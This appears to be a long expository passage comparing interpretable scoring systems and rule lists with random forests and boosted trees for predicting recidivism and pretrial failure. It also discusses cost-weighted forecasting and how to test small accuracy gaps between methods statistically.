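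SLIM predicts only yes or no, and judges often want a probability. RiskSLIM, a later version, replaces the count of errors with the objective that logistic regression minimises, but keeps the whole-number points and the penalty for each term. Rudin gives a RiskSLIM model that predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds one point each for two or more prior arrests, five or more prior arrests, any prior arrest under a local ordinance, and release at age 18 to 24, and subtracts one point for release at 40 or older. Totals from −1 to 4 correspond to risks of 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The 45-year-old with six prior arrests scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, a risk of 50%, if none of the arrests was under a local ordinance.

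### CORELS, a search that proves its answer

SLIM's solver may run out of time before it can show that no better point score exists. For rule lists, Angelino and colleagues built CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), an algorithm that does finish on data of this size. It minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty, λ, for each rule. On the Broward data they set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point to be included.

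The candidates are all possible ordered lists of conditions from a fixed set. For the Broward data, the researchers formed about 122 conditions, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male" or "more than three priors", from 13 yes-or-no features, used singly and in pairs. There are about 25 billion lists of exactly five rules alone.

The search builds lists from the top. In a rule list, the first rule that applies determines the prediction, so rules added further down cannot correct mistakes made higher up. Suppose there are 1,000 people, λ is 0.01, and the best list so far has three rules and 330 errors, for a total of 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36. If two other rules cover 800 people and get 345 of them wrong, any list that starts with those two rules has a total of at least 0.345 + 0.02 = 0.365. The algorithm can discard all such lists, possibly millions of them, without examining any.

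Several other shortcuts also never discard the best list. The search can skip any rule that covers less than a share λ of the people, because such a rule can't improve accuracy enough to offset its penalty. If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the search needs to extend only the more accurate one.

On the Broward data, the most useful shortcut in the CORELS search relies on people whose records look identical. If 60 people share the same sex, age band and number of priors, and 35 of them had a new arrest, every rule list gets at least 25 of them wrong, because it makes the same prediction for all 60. Adding these unavoidable errors to the running total lets the search discard bad lists much earlier. When Angelino and colleagues switched this step off, the search ran out of memory before finishing. With every shortcut on, CORELS typically found the best list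 in about a second, then needed about a minute and some 26 million partial lists to prove it was the best.

The proof covers only the training data, one value of λ and one set of conditions. It doesn't show that the list is the best on new people or that a random forest would do no better. The conditions also reflect human choices, such as the researchers' decision to replace ProPublica's broad age groups with finer ones for young people. The proof does solve the problem with CART, though. If the best possible rule list predicts worse than a random forest, the cause is the use of short rule lists or the set of conditions, and a better search won't help.

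When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and number of priors, CORELS returned this list:

- If the person has more than three priors, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three priors, predict a new arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

CORELS produced exactly this list when trained on each of ten overlapping parts of the data. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a result Dressel and Farid later confirmed with their two-predictor regression. A judge could apply the list's three lines from memory but would need a calculator for the regression. With smaller penalties, the lists grew longer and differed more between training sets, so some of the stability comes from the penalty. CORELS also produced short lists for the New York stop-and-frisk data.

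### Select, regress and round

SLIM and CORELS require specialised software, and SLIM may need hours of computing. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, asked how much accuracy a much cruder method would lose. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Select up to k predictors, adding at each step the one that most improves the fit.
2. Fit a penalised logistic regression to those predictors alone.
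3. Multiply all the weights by the same number, so that the largest becomes M, and round each to the nearest whole number.

The method selects predictors greedily, one at a time, and rounds the weights in its third step, so it uses both of the shortcuts that Rudin's group criticises. Multiplying the weights before rounding them avoids much of the damage, though. With M set to 3, the weights of 1.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4 in the earlier example become 3, 1, 1 and 1, whereas plain rounding gave 1, 0, 0 and 0.

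Jung and colleagues applied the recipe to 165,000 non-violent cases that a large urban prosecutor's office had brought between 2010 and 2015. The outcome was failure to appear in court. Judges had released 69% of these defendants without bail, and 15% of those released later missed a court date. With five predictors, the recipe gave three points for unstable housing and up to two for the type of defence lawyer. After discussions with the prosecutor's office, the researchers kept only two predictors, which people generally accept as fair considerations in bail decisions:

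| Age | Points | Earlier missed court dates | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | None | 0 |
| 21 to 30 | 2 | One | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | Two or more | 3 |
| 51 or older | 0 | | |

A court could release everyone with three points or fewer. A 35-year-old who has missed one court date has three points and would be released, while a 25-year-old with the same history has four and would have to post bail.

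For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest and a penalised logistic regression on all 64 available facts about each case. For every cut-off, they estimated how many defendants each model would release and how many of those would miss court. The two-predictor score did almost exactly as well as the random forest and about as well as the regression. Releasing everyone with three points or fewer would have freed 79% of defendants, and 13.0% of all defendants would have missed a court date. The judges released 69%, with 13.3% missing one.

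Part of this result is estimated, because nobody knows whether a defendant would have appeared if the judge had decided differently. Jung and colleagues estimated these outcomes with a penalised regression trained on a separate third of the cases. Judges might also have known something about the defendants that the records omit. To see how much this could matter, the researchers assumed a hidden trait that doubles the odds of release and can halve or double the odds of missing court. The estimates typically moved by only about half a percentage point. A trait that triples the odds moved them by about one point.

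Using a regression to fill in outcomes could in principle hide an advantage of the forest, because the regression would leave out any interaction that only a forest picks up, such as one between age and type of charge. However, the researchers report that they chose the regression because it predicted missed court dates better than a random forest did, which suggests that there was little such interaction to find.

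They also compared the recipe with SLIM on 21 public datasets from outside criminal justice, on tasks from credit approval to whether a mushroom is poisonous. Both methods could use up to five terms with points from −3 to 3, and both averaged 86% accuracy. With a limit of six hours per model, SLIM found a provably optimal score on seven of the datasets. Even on those seven, the recipe was almost equally accurate. Rudin writes that rounding a logistic regression "does not tend to give accurate models", and this comparison is good evidence against that as a general rule. It suggests that a careful rounding method is enough on many problems, and that direct optimisation matters most where an analyst needs a proof of optimality or has to add constraints, such as a ceiling on false positives.

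Random forests outperformed the short scores on those 21 datasets, with an average AUC of 92% against 87%. The forests had every predictor, an average of 20 per dataset, while the scores had at most five. All the linear models did badly on one chess problem because the result depends on the pieces' positions relative to each other. Since short scores do not match forests everywhere, the near-tie on pretrial cases probably reflects something about pretrial records.

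### Rudin's argument that the trade-off is often a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She allows that some problems may have one, but writes that she has worked on several high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance and has never found one that needed a black box. She criticises a widely known chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows methods becoming less explainable as they become more accurate. She points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She also objects to comparing CART, a method from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018 and concluding that interpretable models are less accurate.

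Her main evidence is that methods tend to perform alike on structured data, meaning tables whose columns already have a clear meaning, such as age or number of arrests. Neural networks have a large advantage on images and sound, where useful features have to be built from pixels or sound waves. Criminal records already contain useful features. For recidivism, she cites the 1994 prisoner study and the first Dutch study.

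The readable CART tree in the Dutch study performed worse, so the study supports her view only if a regression with 21 weights counts as interpretable, as it does by her own usage. Most of the evidence that a very short model nearly matches a black box comes from the 1994 data, where her own group developed the scores, and from the pretrial cases, where others did.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models can end up more accurate because people can see what is wrong with them. In a project on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Much larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the records and correcting them. Most comparisons on crime data don't measure such gains because they keep the dataset fixed and vary only the method.

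The SLIM score for domestic violence in the 1994 study subtracts five points for misconduct in prison, so it is less likely to predict an arrest for domestic violence if a prisoner has broken prison rules. In the data, about 1% of prisoners with a misconduct record had such an arrest, compared with 3.5% of all prisoners. An analyst would want to investigate this, because the difference may only reflect that the states that recorded misconduct rarely recorded domestic violence as a separate offence. A boosted model would probably have used the same pattern, and nobody reading its output would have noticed.

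Her argument about data entry concerns how accurate a tool is in practice. If clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries and a tool needs 130 of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one mistake in their file. A test on clean research data would miss the resulting loss of accuracy. The problem is smaller for COMPAS if equivant is right that only six inputs affect the risk score, since the same error rate would then affect about 6% of defendants. Even so, defendants can check the inputs more easily when a model uses only two or three, and AUC doesn't measure that advantage.

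Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate short models. If many different methods reach about the same accuracy on a dataset, then many different models must be nearly the best (the Rashomon set), and at least one of them is probably simple. She presents this as likely, not proven, and concedes that finding the simple model can take far more computing and expertise than training a black box. Her argument also fits the 1994 table, where the methods were most clearly near-tied on predicting any arrest. On fatal violence they ranged from 0.50 to 0.70, and SLIM fell furthest behind.

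A large set of near-best models would also give a court some choice of model. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) adapts the SLIM search, which normally returns the most accurate point score, to find the score that most favours a chosen group among all those within a fixed margin of the best. This shows how far fairness can vary without much loss of accuracy.

Rudin writes that machine-learning journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains, so researchers have a reason to tune their own method carefully and its rivals carelessly. She is criticising papers that exaggerate the advantage of complex models, but researchers who develop interpretable methods, as she does, have the same reason to leave a random forest at its default settings, since a poorly tuned forest is easier to match.

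Rudin suggests banning black boxes where an interpretable model does equally well. She also offers a weaker rule, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. Vendors would then have to try those methods, and anyone able to build a better interpretable model could criticise a careless attempt. The rule doesn't depend on Rudin being right that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, since a court would see the size of any gap before deciding whether the extra accuracy justified giving up a readable model.

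## The view that flexible models predict better where it matters

Most of the near-ties so far involve common outcomes, such as any new arrest, and measures that average over every possible cut-off. Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has long argued that such comparisons don't fit the needs of probation departments, which worry most about rare, very serious crimes and would accept many false alarms to avoid missing one murder. He favors random forests because they can identify high-risk groups through unusual combinations of traits that no analyst would think to specify, and because an analyst can train them to treat a missed murder as much worse than a false alarm.

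### Irregular boundaries between risk groups

On a chart that plots defendants by age and number of prior convictions, the decision boundary of a model that predicts yes or no is the line between the area it flags and the area it doesn't. A logistic regression on raw age and raw convictions has a straight boundary. Adding the logarithm of convictions and the square of age bends it into a smooth curve, whose general shape the analyst has chosen. A random forest can draw almost any boundary, including one around an isolated patch, such as defendants in their forties with one or two convictions.

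Berk and Justin Bleich made the general argument in a 2013 article in the journal Criminology & Public Policy. When the true boundary is simple, they wrote, most methods will be about equally accurate. When it is complex, methods that adapt to the data will do better, sometimes dramatically. This accounts for the ties in other studies, whose data may have had simple boundaries. An analyst doesn't know the shape of the boundary in advance, so Berk and Bleich saw regression as an unnecessary gamble. (With a few hundred cases a forest is a gamble too, because it may draw its irregular boundary around noise.)

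The journal published several commentaries alongside the article. In one of them, *Linking Prediction and Prevention*, Ridgeway (2013) agreed that regression should no longer be the only tool and noted that good software for random forests and boosting was free. He had written one of the boosting packages. But he also argued, in a line that Zeng and colleagues quote, that a decent transparent model in use will outperform a better one that "sits on a shelf".

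Shawn Bushway's commentary compared Berk and Bleich's article with the first Dutch study by Tollenaar and van der Heijden, also from 2013. According to Zeng and colleagues, the commentary contrasted Berk and Bleich's claim that machine learning predicts substantially more accurately with the Dutch claim that it has no real advantage if people have prepared the data properly. Both claims can be true, because a forest can improve on a regression that uses raw counts but adds little to one that already contains the right curves, as the Dutch regression did.

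An agency could reasonably prefer a random forest, even if an expert's regression would have predicted as well, when it has no analyst who knows which curves to add to a regression or when few people have studied the outcome it is predicting. Few people had studied homicide by people on probation when Berk's group began to forecast it.

### How unequal error costs enter a random forest

Suppose that missing a future murderer is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a person's chance of committing murder is p, the expected harm is 10 × p from not flagging him and 1 − p from flagging him. The two are equal at p = 1/11, or 9.1%, so a department should flag everyone above 9.1% and nobody below. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + R).

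In an ordinary random forest, each tree votes for whichever outcome is more common in the small group a person falls into, so if 1% of people commit the crime being predicted, nearly every tree votes "no" for nearly everyone.

Berk's remedy is to change which cases each tree is trained on. His group had 30,000 training cases in Philadelphia, and 322 of them involved a later charge of homicide or attempted homicide. A normal resample would contain about 1% of such cases. Suppose instead that each tree gets 200 cases drawn from the 322 and 1,840 drawn from the other 29,678, with both sample sizes invented for illustration. The odds of homicide in this sample are ten times the real odds, so a group that is evenly split in the sample has real odds of about one to ten, or a probability of 9.1%. Because the tree predicts the majority outcome in its own sample, it behaves roughly as if its cut-off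 were 9.1%. With 200 cases of each kind, the cut-off would be about 1.1%.

A regression can account for unequal costs without resampling. It gives each person a probability, and the analyst moves the cut-off from 50% to 9.1%. So the ability to use unequal costs doesn't in itself favour forests, and a fair comparison has to apply the same costs to both methods.

Berk, Kriegler and Baek (2005), in *Forecasting Dangerous Inmate Misconduct*, came closer to such a comparison. They tried to predict very serious misconduct, such as assault or drug trafficking, among nearly 10,000 California prisoners. Fewer than 3% of the prisoners were reported for it within two years. Several popular methods did no better than predicting "no" for everyone until the researchers weighted the data to make up for the imbalance. With the weights, the random forest did better than both CART and logistic regression.

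### Forecasting homicide in Philadelphia

*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known application. Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200. In 2006, the department's clients made up 22% of the city's murder arrestees and 16% of its murder victims. The department wanted to know which new clients should get closer attention. It did not plan to use the forecasts to send anyone back to prison.

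The data covered more than 66,000 people who entered supervision between January 2002 and June 2004. The outcome was a charge of homicide or attempted homicide within two years. The predictors were facts already available at intake, including age, sex, race, criminal record, the age at first contact with the adult courts, and features of the neighbourhood. When the researchers pressed officials for a number, they said that a missed case was about ten times as costly as a false alarm. The researchers then adjusted the sample sizes by trial and error until the forest produced about ten false alarms for every missed case. On the people they had set aside for testing, the results were:

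| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of homicide or attempted homicide | 147 | 198 | 345 |
| No such charge | 2,193 | 30,652 | 32,845 |

The forest flagged 7% of the caseload, and this group included 43% of the people who were later charged. About 6.3% of those it flagged were later charged, roughly six times the rate for the whole caseload (1.0%). Berk and colleagues describe an eightfold improvement, which comes from rounding the figures for the training sample. There were still about 15 false alarms for every correct flag. The department then used the forest on new cases at intake, and people it flagged became eligible for a special unit with fewer than 20 clients per officer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi overlooked this system when they counted only one random forest in real use.

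A logistic regression with the same predictors flagged only two of the 30,000 people in the training sample, one of them correctly. Berk and colleagues attributed the difference to nonlinear relationships that were unknown when the analysis began. In the forest, the risk of a homicide charge fell steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then stayed flat. Risk also fell with age at first contact with the adult courts up to age 30, then rose, perhaps because of domestic violence. The first two violent convictions raised the risk sharply.

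Paul Seed, a statistician at King's College London, replied in a letter to the journal that the comparison was unfair to regression (Seed 2009, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*). He pointed out that the regression had flagged people only above a 50% chance of a homicide charge. When 1% of people face such a charge, almost no method will put anyone above 50%. The department's own cost ratio implied a cut-off of 9.1%. Seed asked for a new comparison at that cut-off, against the best possible regression, with separate steps for each year of age and with interactions. The original paper includes neither this comparison nor an AUC for either method, so it doesn't show whether the forest was better than a regression, or by how much.

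Seed also questioned whether the forest was useful at the stated costs. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 10, the forest's errors on the test sample cost 2,193 + 1,980 = 4,173, while flagging nobody would have cost 3,450. The forest did worse because making ten false alarms per missed case is different from having a cost ratio of ten to one. At that cost ratio, flagging someone is worthwhile only if their risk is above 9.1%, and the people flagged had an average risk of 6.3%. Compared with flagging nobody, the forest breaks even at a cost ratio of about 15 to 1 and cuts the total cost by about 36% at 100 to 1.

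Seed seems to have misread a false alarm in Philadelphia as holding someone in prison unnecessarily. The department planned to offer the people it flagged more frequent meetings, therapy and job training. Officials told the researchers that a false alarm would mainly cost them the money spent on these services, which might be worth providing anyway. If so, the true cost ratio was probably well above ten to one, and the forest's flags may have been worth acting on. This defence applies equally to a regression with a low cut-off, so it doesn't answer Seed's complaint about the baseline.

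The forest also had to be trained carefully. The random forest that Zeng and colleagues trained on the 1994 prisoners had an AUC of 0.50 for fatal violence, although they tried many different error costs. One possible reason is that forests often grow each tree until every final group contains only one outcome. Such a group gives the same prediction however the errors are weighted, so changing the weights may have little effect. Changing the mix of cases used to train each tree, as Berk's group did, has a much larger effect.

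### Bail decisions in New York City

A better-known estimate of what flexible models could achieve concerns bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained boosted trees on past cases in New York City. They then simulated releasing as many defendants as the judges had, starting with those at lowest predicted risk. They estimated that this policy could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in missed court dates. The main results use "crime" as shorthand for a missed court date because, under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

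Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Random assignment partly solves this problem, because cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are all known. They simulated jailing those the algorithm rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter judge, then compared the outcomes. A strict judge who chose well would have jailed the same people, but judges released many defendants whom the algorithm rated very risky.

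These figures compare boosted trees with judges, not with a regression. A judge may be tired, or give weight to a defendant's manner in court, and any consistent formula avoids both problems. The gain over judges is therefore weak evidence that the formula has to be complex. In the pretrial cases that Jung and colleagues studied, a two-predictor score did better than the judges and almost exactly as well as a random forest. If New York is similar, a simple score would have achieved much of Kleinberg and colleagues' gain.

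### Turning a small AUC gain into a number of people

Even a small advantage over regression could matter in a system that handles many thousands of cases. Suppose a city has 100,000 defendants, 15,000 of whom would be arrested again if released, and it jails the 25,000 with the highest predicted risk. Suppose also that the risk scores of those who would be arrested again and those who would not follow bell curves of equal width. The city would then jail about 7,120 of the 15,000 if it used a model with an AUC of 0.70, and about 7,520 if it used one with an AUC of 0.72.

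The better model would prevent about 400 more people from being rearrested, cutting arrests among released defendants by about 5%. Because the number in jail stays the same, it would also keep about 400 people out of jail who would not have been rearrested. On this calculation, each additional 0.01 of AUC would prevent about 200 people from being rearrested and keep about 200 others out of jail. Boosted trees led logistic regression by 0.012 in Bansak's Broward test, which would come to roughly 240 people in each group.

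This is the strongest reason not to dismiss gaps of one or two points, and it applies equally to SLIM's usual gap of 0.01 behind the best methods on the 1994 data. But the calculation assumes that the gain is real and spread evenly over the curve. A flexible model could gain 0.02 entirely by ranking low-risk people better, which would make no difference to a court that releases all of them.

### Machine learning on a 43-item questionnaire

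Flexible models might also make better use of information that agencies already collect but combine crudely. The Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) is a widely used assessment in which a trained interviewer answers 43 yes-or-no questions about topics such as criminal history, work, family, friends and drug use. Each "yes" counts as one point, and the total places the person in one of five risk bands. About a trillion different combinations of answers add up to 22, and the LS/CMI treats them all alike.

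Ghasemi, Anvari and colleagues (2020), in *The Application of Machine Learning to a General Risk–Need Assessment Instrument*, asked whether some of those combinations are riskier than others. They used 99,175 assessments from Ontario, where 32% of the people returned to the correctional system on a new conviction within roughly three to four and a half years. They trained three methods on half of the assessments and tested them on the other half. One was a support vector machine, which separates two groups with a curved boundary placed as far as possible from the cases on either side. All three used the same 43 answers as the LS/CMI.

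| Method | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Total LS/CMI score | 73.4% | 0.752 |
| Decision tree | 69.5% | 0.753 |
| Random forest | 73.6% | 0.753 |
| Support vector machine | 70.4% | 0.755 |

Overall, the methods are almost equally accurate. The forest's lead amounts to about 100 more correct predictions in a test set of nearly 50,000 people. The decision tree and the support vector machine were less accurate than the simple total, and only slightly better than predicting "no" for everyone, which would be right 68% of the time.

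Ghasemi and colleagues emphasize the middle of the scale, where the LS/CMI total is least informative. Among people who scored 22, predictions from the total were right 51% of the time and the forest's were right 59% of the time. They also calculated the AUC separately among people with the same total. The LS/CMI's AUC is necessarily 0.5 in these groups because it ranks everyone in them equally. The machine-learning methods had AUCs close to 0.6 for most scores.

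The gain among people with equal totals is consistent with the tie overall. The spread of the scores suggests that only about 3% of pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender have the same total. Raising the AUC from 0.5 to 0.6 on those pairs adds about 0.003 to the overall AUC, the size of the largest lead in the table. The improvement in accuracy at a score of 22 can't extend far beyond that score, though. An eight-point gain for 15% of people would have raised overall accuracy by 1.2 points, but it rose by 0.2.

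An improvement from chance to 59% may still be useful to an officer deciding about someone in the middle of the scale. But the study doesn't show that this improvement requires a forest. Its baseline gives every answer the same weight, and a logistic regression with 43 different weights would also separate people who score 22. Ghasemi and colleagues found that some items mattered much more than others, especially a past breach of supervision and three or more current offences. A regression could use those differences as easily as a forest. Without a regression in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better weights and how much from combinations of answers.

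### Baselines in other studies that report a gain

The same problem affects other studies that favour machine learning. *Comparing conventional and machine learning approaches to risk assessment* found that conventional predictions from a domestic abuse questionnaire were less accurate than a rule that uses only the base rate. Algorithms trained on the same questionnaire did better when missed cases were weighted more heavily than false alarms, and algorithms trained on two years of criminal history did better still. Adding the questionnaire to the criminal histories helped little. The comparison gives a police force good reason to replace its protocol, but the protocol was so weak that a regression might have beaten it too.

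In a 2016 study of 40,000 people released from Minnesota prisons, which Ghasemi and colleagues describe, Grant Duwe and KiDeuk Kim found that machine learning outperformed the old practice of adding up equally weighted items. *An Empirical Comparison of Supervised Learning Algorithms to Predict Recidivism* (Duwe and Kim, 2017) compared 12 algorithms on 27,772 people released in the same state. The newer methods generally did better than traditional ones such as logistic regression. For general reoffending, random forests had an AUC of 0.781 and a form of boosting had 0.777. Ghasemi and colleagues call the improvement modest, and the best method varied across ten combinations of sex and type of reoffending. The 2017 study is better evidence for flexible models than the comparison with a simple tally, but its gains fall well short of the dramatic ones that Berk and Bleich thought possible.

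More recent reviews haven't found a consistent advantage either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of black-box models, which reported AUCs from 0.68 to 0.99. The review kept the best-performing model from each paper and included no regressions, so this range doesn't show how much black-box models improve on simpler methods.

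Kozhevnikova and colleagues also doubted the figures. They rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias, and only three had tested a model on data from another place or period. Under their guideline, flexible methods need more than 20 cases of violence per predictor. Only six of the 40 models had that many, and half had fewer than ten. Overfitting is likely with so few cases, and an AUC of 0.99 for human violence is hard to believe. The Philadelphia forest also fell short of the guideline, with 322 cases for 21 predictors, or about 15 per predictor, but its results held up on more than 33,000 new people. Kozhevnikova and colleagues nevertheless see some promise in these methods for identifying high-risk people, and recommend using black-box algorithms only for highly complex data.

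## Are the differences larger than the variation between test folds?

Most of the gaps between methods in these studies are about one percentage point of accuracy or 0.01 of AUC. A gap that small can matter in a large court system, but it can also come from luck in who ended up in the test set. Researchers usually check for this by looking at how much a method's result changes from one cross-validation fold to the next. On the Broward data, results varied far more between folds than between methods. The methods may well perform equally, but the size of the variation between folds doesn't show that they do.

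### Ten methods on the same ten folds

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS, their algorithm for finding optimal rule lists, on the 6,907 Broward records without missing data. They split the records into ten folds of about 690 people each.

CORELS was compared with eight other methods trained on the same people: logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest, AdaBoost (a form of boosting), CART and C4.5 (which both grow trees one split at a time), RIPPER (which grows rules greedily and then prunes them) and scalable Bayesian rule lists (which sample many lists and favour the more probable ones). These eight ran at default settings. The tenth method was COMPAS, at the cut-off that ProPublica had used.

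Across the ten folds, CORELS had an average accuracy of 0.665 (standard deviation 0.018) and COMPAS had an average of 0.660 (standard deviation 0.019). Angelino and colleagues report no statistically significant differences among any of the methods, but do not name the test they used. They add that the difference between folds was "far larger than the difference between algorithms".

The COMPAS figure is close to the 65% in ProPublica's table and the 65.4% that Dressel and Farid reported. The small differences are probably due to which records each team kept. All of these figures come from the file with the surplus reoffenders, but that flaw affected all ten methods, so it doesn't obviously favour any one of them.

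CORELS and COMPAS made similar kinds of mistake, which equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee. Among black defendants, and again among white defendants, the two models had similar true positive rates (the share of reoffenders flagged) and false positive rates (the share of non-reoffenders flagged). Both rates were much higher for black defendants in both models. Angelino and colleagues suggest the records may explain this, since black defendants in the file tended to be younger and had 4.4 past crimes on average, against 2.6 for white defendants.

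### What a spread of 0.018 means

If a model is right about 66.5% of people in the long run, the number it gets right in a fold of 692 people will vary like the number of heads in 692 tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.665 × 0.335 / 692), or 0.018, enough to account for all of the spread that Angelino and colleagues observed. The model would make about 460 correct predictions per fold, give or take 12. With ten folds, its best and worst results would typically differ by five or six percentage points even if the model never changed.

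COMPAS provides a check on this reasoning, because nobody refitted it. It applied the same formula to every fold, so its results could vary only because the people varied, and its spread was as large as that of CORELS. Training CORELS afresh for each fold therefore seems to have added very little variation. (A standard deviation computed from ten numbers is itself uncertain by about a quarter, so a small contribution could be hiding there.)

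The rule lists also barely changed between folds. In about seven of the ten, CORELS predicted a new charge for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three priors, and for anyone with more than three priors. In the others, it added a rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. The prediction for a 24-year-old with two priors therefore depended on which tenth of the records the researchers had set aside. Overall accuracy hardly depends on whether the list includes the extra rule, because a rule that appears in only some folds must improve accuracy by almost exactly the half-point penalty for adding it.

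### Both methods face the same people

The spread across folds is the wrong measure for judging a gap between two methods, partly because it describes accuracy on a single fold. Each method's average accuracy is based on all 6,907 people, each tested once. The standard error of that average is √(0.665 × 0.335 / 6,907), or about 0.006, a third of the spread.

More importantly, all the methods made predictions for the same people. A fold that happens to contain many young men with long records who stayed out of trouble will lower every method's accuracy, and this shared effect cancels out when one method's accuracy is subtracted from another's. Suppose, as an extreme case, that model A is right about everyone model B is right about, plus seven more people in every fold. The spread between folds would still be 1.8 points, nearly twice the one-point gap between the models, but A would be better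 in all ten folds, which is very unlikely to be luck.

When two models give yes-or-no predictions, a proper test therefore uses only the people on whom they disagree, since on everyone else both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models disagree on 15% of the 6,907 people, or about 1,036. If the models are equally good, each will be right on roughly half of them, with the same random variation as in 1,036 coin tosses. The standard error of the gap in accuracy is then √(0.15 / 6,907), or 0.0047. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on one test set, uses this idea.

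By the usual 5% standard, a measured gap counts as significant once it exceeds about two standard errors, here 0.009. If the true gap is exactly 0.009, the measured gap will fall short of that half the time. For the test to succeed four times in five, the true gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.013. The figures depend on how often the models disagree:

| Share of people on whom the models disagree | Standard error of the gap | True gap found half the time | True gap found four times in five |
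|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0027 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| 15% | 0.0047 | 0.009 | 0.013 |
| 30% | 0.0066 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

CORELS's accuracy was 0.005 higher than COMPAS's, a difference of about 35 people. With 15% disagreement between the two, CORELS was right in about 535 of the disputed cases and COMPAS in about 501, a gap that chance could easily produce. But if CORELS really were half a percentage point more accurate, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five.

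The same problem affects the other Broward comparisons. Bansak's boosted trees were about 0.7 points more accurate than his logistic regression. If the two methods gave different predictions for 15% of people, a test would need about 24,000 people to detect a true gap of that size four times in five, more than three times as many as the whole file contains. His 95% intervals for the two methods overlap almost entirely, but they are about as wide as chance alone would make them for samples of 1,000 people. If both methods were tested on the same samples, boosting could have been ahead in most of them and the intervals would look the same. The Dutch test set of 10,000 people was a little more sensitive, and with the same rate of disagreement it could detect a gap of about 1.1 points four times in five.

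Comparing ten methods at once makes it easier to mistake chance for a real difference. If all ten were equally accurate and each pair disagreed on 15% of people, the highest and lowest accuracies would still typically differ by about one percentage point, so a gap of that size is little evidence that the methods differ. Ten methods also make 45 pairs, and even if all the methods were equally accurate, about two pairs would look significantly different at the 5% level unless the researchers applied a stricter threshold.

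### Overlapping training sets

The calculations so far compare the accuracy of two already trained models. Researchers usually want to know whether a random forest trained on another sample of Broward defendants would beat a rule list trained on that same sample. The answer depends on chance in the training data as well as in the test data. Ten folds contain little information about how much results vary with the training data, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Everyone in one test fold is also in the training data for the other nine.

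The ordinary paired t-test does not account for the overlap between training sets. It divides the mean of the ten per-fold differences between two methods by a standard error computed as if those differences were independent. The overlap tends to make them positively correlated, in which case the test overstates the evidence that the methods differ.

Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, corrected the ordinary test for correlation between results. If J results each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The sample variance S², which researchers can compute, averages only σ² × (1 − ρ), because the part that all the results share doesn't show up as differences between them. Estimating the variance of the mean from S² therefore requires multiplying it by 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ), whereas the ordinary test multiplies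 it by 1/J.

ρ is unknown and can't be estimated well from one dataset. Nadeau and Bengio substituted the share of the data in the test set. That value would be right for repeated random splits if a model's errors depended on the test person and the size of the training set, but not on which people were in the training set. The ratio ρ/(1 − ρ) is then the size of the test set divided by the size of the training set. For ten folds it is 1/9, so the variance factor is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211 instead of 0.1, and the standard error is 45% larger.

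For two models that disagree on 15% of the Broward people, an accuracy gap would be significant from about 0.011 under the ordinary t-test on ten folds and from about 0.015 under the corrected test. The correction matters much more when researchers repeat cross-validation many times. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, gives an example with 50 paired results, an average difference of 0.025 and a standard deviation of 0.040. The p-value is 0.000055 under the ordinary test and 0.091 under the corrected one, with a test set one-ninth the size of the training set. The ordinary test treats every new split of the same people as fresh data, so researchers could make a trivial gap significant by re-splitting often enough.

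Simulations support the correction. Nadeau and Bengio drew 500 samples of 300 images each from a large dataset of distorted printed capital letters, and compared a decision tree with a method that copies the label of the most similar known image. Each test was supposed to wrongly report a difference 10% of the time. The uncorrected test did so far more often, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below.

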